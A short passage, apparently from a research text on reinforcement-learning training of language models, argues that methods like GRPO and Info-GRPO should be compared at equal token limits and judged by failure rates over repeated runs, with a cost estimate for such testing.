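Experiments should test every method at each token limit, including limits well beyond 8,192. Hu and colleagues found that Info-GRPO's AIME 2025 score rose from 37.08% to 45.83% as the training limit grew from about 2,000 tokens to 8,000, which they take as a sign that the method helps most with long responses. But they did not test GRPO at the shorter limits, and a longer limit may help any method by letting the model finish its work.

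The most useful addition would be a failure rate over repeated runs, instead of results from only the best checkpoint. Developers would define failure in advance, for example as a doubling of the share of truncated responses without a gain in accuracy, or a tail probability above 0.01% per token. They would also sample some test responses from the full vocabulary, as in training, because the usual test settings remove unlikely tokens and can hide a rise in their probability.

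Estimating a failure rate reliably takes many runs. If a method has no failures in five runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After twenty runs without a failure, the upper bound is 14%. The Skywork baseline used 32 GPUs, so its 2,700 steps took roughly 10,000 GPU-hours, and twenty such runs would take roughly 200,000. Most groups would have to do the repeated tests on smaller models and use the largest only for a few long runs with the most promising remedies.
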